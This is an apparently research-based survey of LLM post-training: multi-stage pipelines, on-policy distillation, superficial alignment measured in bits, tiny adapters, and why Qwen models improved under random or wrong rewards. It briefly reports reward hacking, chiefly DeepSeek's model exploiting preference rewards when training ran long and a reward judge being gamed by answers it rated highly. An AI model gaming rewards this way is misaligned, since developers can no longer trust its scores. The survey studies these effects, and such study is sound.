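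To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers with ArenaHard's prompt format. Part of the rise in the ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3 may therefore come from learning to write answers that a similar judge rates highly.

Some of the repairs had drawbacks. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. In the last stage, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training led the model to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* calls it an open challenge to scale up pure reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

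### Pipelines in 2026

DeepSeek still used several stages of post-training when it had a much larger base model. This is a good test of whether a stronger base makes the extra stages unnecessary, because the company also had more experience with the simple recipe than almost anyone. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, using SFT and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one model.

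The method for combining them is on-policy distillation. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student model writes the answers itself, and the specialists act as its teachers by supplying their own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training minimizes

L = Σ w_i · KL(π_student ‖ π_i),

where π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight. The KL divergence is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that the specialist considers unlikely. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, on the kind of text it actually produces, whereas a correctness reward gives one number for the whole answer.

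Several other developers have adopted a similar design. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to third-party notes, this involved nine specialists, all trained after an initial round of SFT. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agent tasks and one for alignment. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained five specialists with reinforcement learning and averaged their weights, partly to avoid having to stabilize training on all domains at once.

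| Model | Separate specialists | Method of combining them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | On-policy distillation |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | On-policy distillation |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | On-policy distillation |
| Beam | 2 | On-policy distillation |
| K2-Horizon | 5 | Weight merging, with more SFT after reinforcement learning |

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a smaller model meant to run on a user's device. This model also went through SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, although its base had already been produced by distillation.

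On the whole, pipelines have become longer, including within the Solar family. In January, the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) described SFT followed by reinforcement learning. By July, the model's successor had those two stages, then the twelve specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then the distillation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the same alternation of SFT and reinforcement learning in R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It recommends a single pass for people with small budgets and says they lose little by it.

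Parts of the pipeline did get simpler. Beam's SFT phase is short and mainly teaches response formats and tool-use syntax, with some reasoning behavior, before large-scale reinforcement learning. For tasks that no rule can check, DeepSeek-V4 judged answers itself using written rubrics, replacing the usual reward model trained on extensive human rankings. Reinforcement learning improved both its judging and its answers. This still required human annotation, but only a small, varied set.

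Developers also have a reason unrelated to the base model to avoid pure reinforcement learning. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), this method reduces what a model inherits from a teacher but makes the model more dependent on the checker and the choice of questions. A company that already has good specialist models has little to gain from starting over without them.

These descriptions show what developers find worthwhile, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of what a strong base needs. None of them includes the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train one copy of a base with the full pipeline and another with a minimal one, then compare the two across all the domains. The added stages may also reflect more ambitious goals, since R1-Zero mostly had to solve self-contained problems, while the 2026 models also have to search the web,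 repair software and use tools for long periods.

### Preparing a base model for agents

Agent tasks have also lengthened the preparation before post-training. In October 2026, NVIDIA researchers published an open mid-training recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. About 41% of the training tokens come from proposed code changes and the discussions around them, and 20% from whole software repositories. Records of agents at work make up 10%, and another 20% repeats earlier pretraining data so the model doesn't forget it.

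Two Nemotron models, Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Super (120 billion), were given the same SFT with and without this stage, then tested on software engineering.

| Test | Lightning, without | Lightning, with 500B tokens | Super, without | Super, with 280B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
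| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 35.5% | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE (long tasks) | – | – | 11.7% | 15.7% |

The smaller model improved on every test. The larger one improved clearly on the hardest test but did slightly worse on two others, so a stronger base model may need less of this preparation for ordinary tasks. Each comparison is a single run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points could be noise.

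The full SFT in these experiments used 100 billion tokens, roughly 9,000 times as many as the 11 million or so that LIMA trained on, counting repeats. An earlier version of Lightning without mid-training scored 48.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual after 33 billion tokens of SFT and 55.9% after 100 billion. A few examples in the right format are evidently not enough to train a good software agent, even from a strong base model.

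More SFT is also only a partial answer, because the researchers have seen very long SFT reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. They therefore moved some of the learning into mid-training. In a 20-step check of reinforcement learning, with one run for each version of Lightning, the mid-trained version kept its lead and earned 4.3% more reward during training. Its answers were 12% shorter, and it broke the required format about a tenth as often.

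The run was short because clear gains over a strong SFT checkpoint were hard to get with the smaller model, and reinforcement learning on the larger one cost too much. It is therefore still unknown whether mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning for this recipe.

### Polish, breadth and core ability

Defenders of the simpler view can reply that most of the added stages add polish and breadth, while the core ability comes from the base model and a short run of reinforcement learning. R1's mathematics and science scores are their best evidence. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) offers similar evidence for chat models. When base models were given a few examples in the prompt and rough hints about what the answer should contain, their answers were as similar to those of tuned models as the tuned models' answers were to each other. Some of that similarity comes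 from the hints, though.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports a more limited version of the reply. The researchers isolated the superficial part of what alignment changes and added only that part to a model. It accounted for much of alignment's effect, particularly on safety and toxic language, but tasks requiring reasoning or an understanding of context still depended on deeper changes.

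The reply is convincing for R1's readable summaries and single-language reasoning. It is less convincing for programming, where R1 improved substantially on R1-Zero even though both could learn from test cases. It is harder still to apply to agents, because recovering from a failed command after an hour of work on a repository isn't polish in the ordinary sense, though one can always argue that the base model's pretraining data included people doing something similar.

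Lambert concedes in Interconnects that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. That assumption may be sensible when training a model, but it makes the claim that post-training only draws out existing abilities very hard to refute. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because the same gain could come from a small change to the base model or from a great deal of new learning.

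## How much information post-training adds to a base model

Defenders and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have mostly measured different things. LIMA counted training examples, and URIAL used a prompt with no training. Other researchers count the parameters a method changes, while Raghavendra and colleagues tracked how long scores kept rising as they added examples. These quantities have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether a thousand examples add more or less information than a million changed parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) converts them all to bits.

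### Task complexity

A task T, in their framework, consists of a set of questions, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is defined the same way, except that the program can also use a model's weights, θ. Without a language model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would need code to interpret English and plan a solution. With a good model, it might need only a short prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

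Each type of minimal method corresponds to a type of program:

- For a fine-tuning set, the program stores the examples in compressed form, unpacks them, trains the model on them and then answers questions. The model itself does the compression. A token to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and one with probability 1/1,000 costs about ten.
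- An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. The program stores these weights, usually at 16 bits each.
- For a prompt, the program stores the compressed text and puts it before every question.

The Python script that runs all this counts toward the length, but the software libraries it imports do not.

Any measured length is only an upper bound on the complexity. If a 10,000-bit program works, a shorter one may also exist, and no general procedure can find the shortest. Comparing two models this way therefore means comparing the shortest programs that researchers have found for each.

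### What a few kilobytes can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and the instruction-following test IFEval. They used checkpoints from the end of main pretraining, before mid-training.

With a minimal prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction following required larger programs, slightly over 1.25 megabytes for the best scores.

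Most of the 4,358 bits may be code. The shortest programs were generally prompts, and the script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, its text took up only 654 bits, or about 80 bytes. Such a short text is very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. The base model probably scored low at first because it wasn't giving the kind of answer the test expected.

Larger models reached higher scores with shorter programs.

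| Pretrained model | Best or nearly best GSM8K score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo3 7B | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 32B | 78.4% | 151 kilobytes |

This fits the view that size makes post-training simpler, but SmolLM3 has a different developer and different training data, so only the two Olmo models make a fair comparison.

SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes is also a very loose bound. Storing three billion weights at 16 bits each takes about that much space, so the program evidently replaces the entire model. But full fine-tuning produced those weights from a training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training exactly would need only about 4 megabytes to get the same score.

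### Before and after post-training

The experiments also compared random, pretrained and post-trained weights. With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K or 26.6% on IFEval. With pretrained weights, the best scores were 67.6% and 68.5%, so pretraining made strong performance reachable.

Post-training raised SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 2.5 × 10⁷ bits for IFEval, whereas programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely helped the post-trained models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training brings out abilities the base model already has.

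The drop in program length doesn't show whether post-training added a new ability or made an old one easier to access, because when the post-trained weights count as θ, the length excludes everything post-training added. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, and both models' post-training included material for GSM8K and IFEval. A better test would be to find the shortest program that raises the pretrained model to the post-trained model's score. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, the best program fell 24 points short. That gap isn't due to post-training alone, because the post-trained model had also gone through mid-training.

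The results partly support both defenders and critics. A few kilobytes can take a pretrained model to a good score on some tasks, but the last part of the improvement can take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition for this reason. They don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial, so their measure makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it.

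*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, an earlier attempt to separate superficial from deep knowledge, counted as superficial only what a model could gain from changes to its output layer. In the new experiments, training only that layer produced long, inaccurate programs. Changes deeper in the network can evidently take fewer bits.

### Learning with 13 parameters

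Researchers were measuring the size of fine-tuning changes well before LIMA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers and used a fixed random projection to spread them over all of a model's weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(v),

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is the list of d trainable numbers and P is the projection. They took the smallest d that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score as an estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. For judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers and the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. The dimension fell as pretraining went on, and larger models generally had lower ones.

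Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted intrinsic dimension as a description length, which for RoBERTa-Large was less than a kilobyte. But the threshold was lenient, because a model only had to reach 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the model needs only 76.5%, on a yes-or-no task where random guessing gets half the answers right.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

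W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W acts most strongly, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the coefficients v, which all the layers can share. Training 13 coefficients (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120.

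Morris and colleagues think this is because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per sampled answer, while SFT trains a model to imitate every token, including irrelevant ones. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) provide some support in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* When they trained the same adapter to the same accuracy on three-digit addition, it stored about three times as much information about its training examples with SFT as with GRPO. They also found that LoRA adapters, a common type, could store only 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, so counting 16 bits per parameter probably overstates the information in an adapter.

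The 13-parameter result needs some caution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, so it isn't a base model. The untrained model's GSM8K score is also inconsistent, at 76% in one set of results and 88.2% in another. In the second set, training 13 parameters raises the model's average on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Morris and colleagues took the untrained scores in that set from Zeng and colleagues, who report them for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. If the trained model was the Instruct version, some of the apparent gain came from Alibaba's post-training.

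Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, avoid this problem. Training 196 parameters raised its average score from 37.2% to 43.7%, training 392 raised it to 52.8%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 59.5%. Training 392 parameters thus gave about 70% of the full gain.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) independently tested TinyLoRA on ten models. With GRPO, the Qwen2.5-7B base gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 from 4 parameters, 16.9 from 256, and 28.5 from an ordinary adapter with 81 million. The Instruct version gained only 2.9 points even from an ordinary adapter. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points from four or fewer parameters, so the most striking results seem specific to Qwen.

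Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested the models only on mathematics.

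A small number of parameters is weak evidence for that explanation, because even a few numbers can change a model's behavior differently for each question. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) therefore tests a more restricted adapter, which adds one vector at each layer, identical for every question. The frozen model must then do all the computation that depends on the question. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, most of them already instruction-tuned, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary adapter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters and the ordinary adapter had 9.2 million.

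This is good evidence that much of adaptation consists of selecting abilities a model already has. But the fixed vectors also matched an ordinary adapter at learning an arbitrary letter cipher, which the models couldn't have learned in pretraining. A short program can therefore also contain something entirely new, since the key to a 26-letter substitution cipher takes only about 88 bits.

### Short programs can be hard to find

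A short program can take a lot of work to find, so post-training isn't necessarily easy just because a tiny change is enough. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², possible settings. If one random guess in a million works, finding one that works takes about a million attempts, although 20 bits are enough to record which guess it was. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a practical search needs guidance from gradients or rewards.

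Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they measure the final program and "not the size of the procedure generating it". In the GSM8K experiments of Morris and colleagues, each run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, producing 90,000 answers. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so they sampled about 1.9 million answers for every adapter size. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million answers.

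Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the most direct evidence that a short program can be hard to find. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary adapter, then distilled it into a student that could change only a few TinyLoRA parameters. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance, with an update that compressed to about one fifteen-thousandth of the size. In mathematics, distillation produced about 10% more reward than reinforcement learning applied directly to the same few parameters for the same number of steps. This means there was a better short program than the one direct training found within those steps.

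*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that a small update can reproduce the gains from a larger search. In four pairs of models, an adapter with less than 0.5% of the base model's parameters matched the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Distillation needed only 100 problems, but the teacher had already done the exploration during its own training.

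The search can sometimes take far fewer samples than GRPO uses. Kulkarni and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next setting. With four or fewer parameters, this method passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 sampled answers, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. However, the average gains were only 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500, and the method fell behind GRPO with 64 or more parameters.

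In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) searched for better models with almost no guidance. They made up to 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, kept the 50 versions that did best on a small training set, and combined their answers by voting. This mostly matched or beat GRPO with the same amount of training computation, although answering a question takes 50 times as much computation. Helpful changes became more common as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method failed on the small, older GPT-2 and on models with no pretraining. If strong base models have many better versions close to them in weight space, post-training them takes less search as well as shorter programs.

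Other explanations account for much of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the answer format and 12.3 came from solving new problems. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing any weights. They added fixed random numbers to the model's next-token scores, again keeping the best 50 versions and taking a vote. On MATH-500, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes with the same number of guesses.

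A majority vote over ordinary samples, with no selection, reached 77.7%. Voting helps only when the correct answer is already the most common, so most of this improvement did not require searching for a better model. Dufour and colleagues found that selection still mattered on weaker models, because it removed unreliable versions before the vote.

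## Why Qwen models improved under random and wrong rewards

A small change can bring out much of a base model's ability, and a search can sometimes find that change with very little guidance. With Qwen models, reinforcement learning seemed to need no guidance at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that depended only loosely on correctness or not at all. The model's score on the competition problems of MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points when a coin toss decided every reward, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were based on the true answers.

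Researchers have offered three main explanations. One is that GRPO strengthens behaviors a model already has, whatever the reward. Another is that the pretraining data included the test questions. The third is that the model's starting score understated its ability, so much of the apparent gain was not real.

### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems, with 16 sampled answers to each question, and changed only the rule for the reward:

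- With true answers, a response earned a reward of 1 if its final result was correct.
- For majority vote, the untrained model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer served as the key.
- For wrong labels, the researchers kept only questions on which the most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that gave this wrong answer.
- For random rewards, every response had an even chance of earning 1, whatever it contained.
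- For the format reward, a response only had to put something in the box meant for the final answer.

The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows its scores after 300 steps, along with the result of training on a single example.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| One example, true answer | 75.4% | 26.0 |
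| Wrong labels | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 |

One-example reinforcement learning, which Yiping Wang and others introduced earlier in 2025, repeatedly gives the model the same question and rewards correct answers. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so a gain of 26.0 points already suggested that training mostly changed how the model approached problems it could solve. Shao and colleagues tried the same example on other models. It worked well on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the rest. The results also depended on the training recipe. Their version took the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8%, while the checkpoint Wang's group released scored 71.2%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that surprising results of this kind depend on how well the model already matches the task.

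Shao and colleagues suggest that wrong labels could still reward mostly sound reasoning because many of them were close to the true answer. A response also had to state a readable final answer to earn the reward, so this was partly a format reward.

Random rewards have no such excuse. It might seem that they work because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, but then most of the penalized answers are correct too, and GRPO weighs the two against each other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward rules, give the general formula. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, the average learning signal shrinks by the factor

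J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

For a coin toss, both probabilities are one-half and J is zero, so the model should learn nothing.

### Other models and newer questions

The effect was mostly confined to Qwen. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models, including versions of Llama 3 and of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo2-7B improved substantially when rewards were based on true answers but stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards. The Llama models, which respond weakly even to ordinary rewards, mostly stayed flat or got worse. Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly under every reward except the random one.

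Within the Qwen family, the effect of random rewards depended on model size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved within 50 training steps, while the 1.5B model took more than 100 to benefit. The smaller model also gained only 4.9 points on the AMC, another mathematics contest. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from pretraining that random rewards can bring out.

The gains also depended on when the test was published. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong labels each raised the 7B model's score by 10.2 points, while true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after all these models were released, rewards other than true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true answers had a clear advantage. Each exam has only 30 questions, so a difference of one or two points is probably noise. Even so, the two exams are similar, and a method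 that improves mathematical reasoning should help on both.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that the training might have strengthened, and found that the model often used Python in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained code, although the model could not run it. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, correctly predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

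The model solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Under the wrong-label and format rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly but reached 95.6%. When rewards were based on true answers, the share rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so informative rewards evidently did more than increase the use of code.

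Some other models often wrote code but were less accurate when they did. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Most of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped writing code. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2, also wrote code often and was less accurate with it. The Llama models and the base OLMo2-7B did not write code.

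The correlation could be misleading, since the model might use code more often on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore encouraged code use directly, without training, by making each answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Answer starts with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
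| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Nathan Lambert and his colleagues also tried a reward that checked only whether an answer contained the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers after 20 steps, and its score rose. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the training's effect on these models is to make them use code more.

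This can't be the whole explanation. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share of code from 65.0% to 95.6% would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is less than half of the gain from random rewards. The estimate is rough, because the model may have switched to code on problems unusually suited to it. But another experiment also suggests that the shift to code wasn't the only cause. When the researchers rewarded answers that matched wrong labels only if they contained no Python, the model improved just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. The same restriction did eliminate the gain from the format reward.

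Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and that rewarding them for not doing so raised their scores too. They present code as a case study, and think there may be many habits like it that go along with correct answers and are easy to strengthen.

### How clipping could favor old habits

To explain why random rewards would strengthen any particular habit, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip on changes in a token's probability. They used the common limit of 20% and updated the model eight times on each batch of answers, which allowed the probabilities to drift.

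When a token's probability has risen above its upper limit, clipping cancels the increase that training would make if the token's answer won the coin toss, but not the decrease if it lost. Averaged over many tosses, the probability moves back down. Below the lower limit, clipping cancels only decreases, so the probability moves back up. Between the limits, the increases and decreases cancel out.

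| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Upper limit | Average effect of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | Upward push below 0.68, never a downward one |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | Upward push below 0.016, downward push above 0.024 |

The likely token's upper limit is above 1, so its probability can rise without ever reaching it, while the unlikely token is pushed back down after rising by only 0.004. Over many updates, this should concentrate probability on what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes useful code. A model without a helpful habit of this kind would not benefit, which would explain the results for Llama and OLMo2.

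The researchers tested this by removing the clip's effect in three ways. In one version they deleted the clip from the code, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which left no time for drift. With the clip, random rewards made the model's tokens more probable on average, increased its use of code and raised its score. Without it, the average score did not improve in any of the three versions. The two versions with one update per batch are weaker tests because they made only an eighth as many updates. In the version with the clip deleted, results varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high scores.

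The model gained 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a random reward, although it improved at different speeds. At 0.1%, about one of the 1,024 answers in each batch earned a reward. The model did not change when no answers were rewarded.

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues called the clipping account a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they made clipping their main explanation and said more plainly that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

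### The case against clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with nearly the same settings and got almost the opposite result. Random rewards could lower the score when the clip was on, and often raised it when the clip was off.

They also argue that clipping is too rare to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and from this they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

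This calculation can't refute the clipping account, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part pushes in a different direction each time and largely cancels out, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A steady push grows in proportion to that number. If the clip's push were 1/17 as large and always in the same direction, its total would match the ordinary part's after 17², or about 290, updates. Three hundred steps with eight updates each make 2,400. However, the true ratio may be well above 17, and the clip surely doesn't always push the same way, so this doesn't show that the clipping account is correct.

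The training runs are better evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the clip made the model's output more predictable, as Shao and colleagues would expect, and that removing it made the output more varied. But the score could rise with or without the clip. When they trained the model on harder problems from past AIME exams, its output again became more predictable and its score fluctuated without improving, because concentrating on likely answers helps only if those answers are good.

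Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) may help explain the disagreement. They found that PPO and GRPO under random rewards could raise a model's score considerably or lower it. Two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, stayed flat under random rewards and improved only when rewards were based on true answers. They also tried GRPO on a bandit problem, a simple choice among options with no language model involved. GRPO drifted toward the options that were more likely at the start, whereas plain policy gradient did not. This supports Shao and colleagues' general claim that GRPO favors what is already likely. The varied results also suggest that a consistent gain under random rewards is one of several possible outcomes rather than a rule.

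### Which models can afford random rewards

Chen and colleagues propose that the important factor is how often the model is already right. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With a true reward, the correct answers' rewards exceed the group average by a combined total of

n(G − n) / G.

With coin tosses, this total is zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the difference the damage from random rewards, and they show that its variance is a quarter of its expected value. In a group of 16 with 8 correct answers, the expected damage is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct answers, the expected damage falls to 1.75 and the variance to 0.44. They also prove that when most answers are correct, more of the damage comes from correct answers that get no reward than from wrong answers that get one.

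This fits their observation that training was smoother for models that started near 70% than for those near 50%. But the expected damage equals the entire signal that a true reward would have given, no matter how strong the model is. So the formula can show why a strong model has little to lose from random rewards, but something else must raise its score. The formula also treats 2 correct answers out of 16 the same as 14.

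Their experiments on other models are more informative. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. Training then broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved on AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the weakest model they tried, did not show similar gains.

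Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't specific to Qwen-Math and that memorized test questions can't explain it. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is harder to accept because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher. These strong models had also been trained extensively on worked solutions, so we can learn little from them about what a base model needs. Plain Llama models got worse under random rewards, as Shao and colleagues had found.

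### Had the model seen the test?

Contamination would explain why the gains were large on old tests and small on new ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by giving models only the first part of each test question. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

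The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

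Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, against 2.4% for Llama. This is about the clearest evidence of contamination possible without access to the training data. A strong mathematician could guess how some questions end, but not the exact wording of half of them. The model's ability to complete questions also disappears on those written after it was built.

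It doesn't follow that random rewards worked by bringing back memorized answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues built a set of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. A program generated expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The results often had long decimals, which the model almost never got exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for an answer a when the true value was b:

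r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose true value is 100 would earn about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. When the reward was based on the correct answers, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 answers it gave before this training. Random rewards and wrong labels brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the format. These gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding the model for being wrong quickly ruined its performance.

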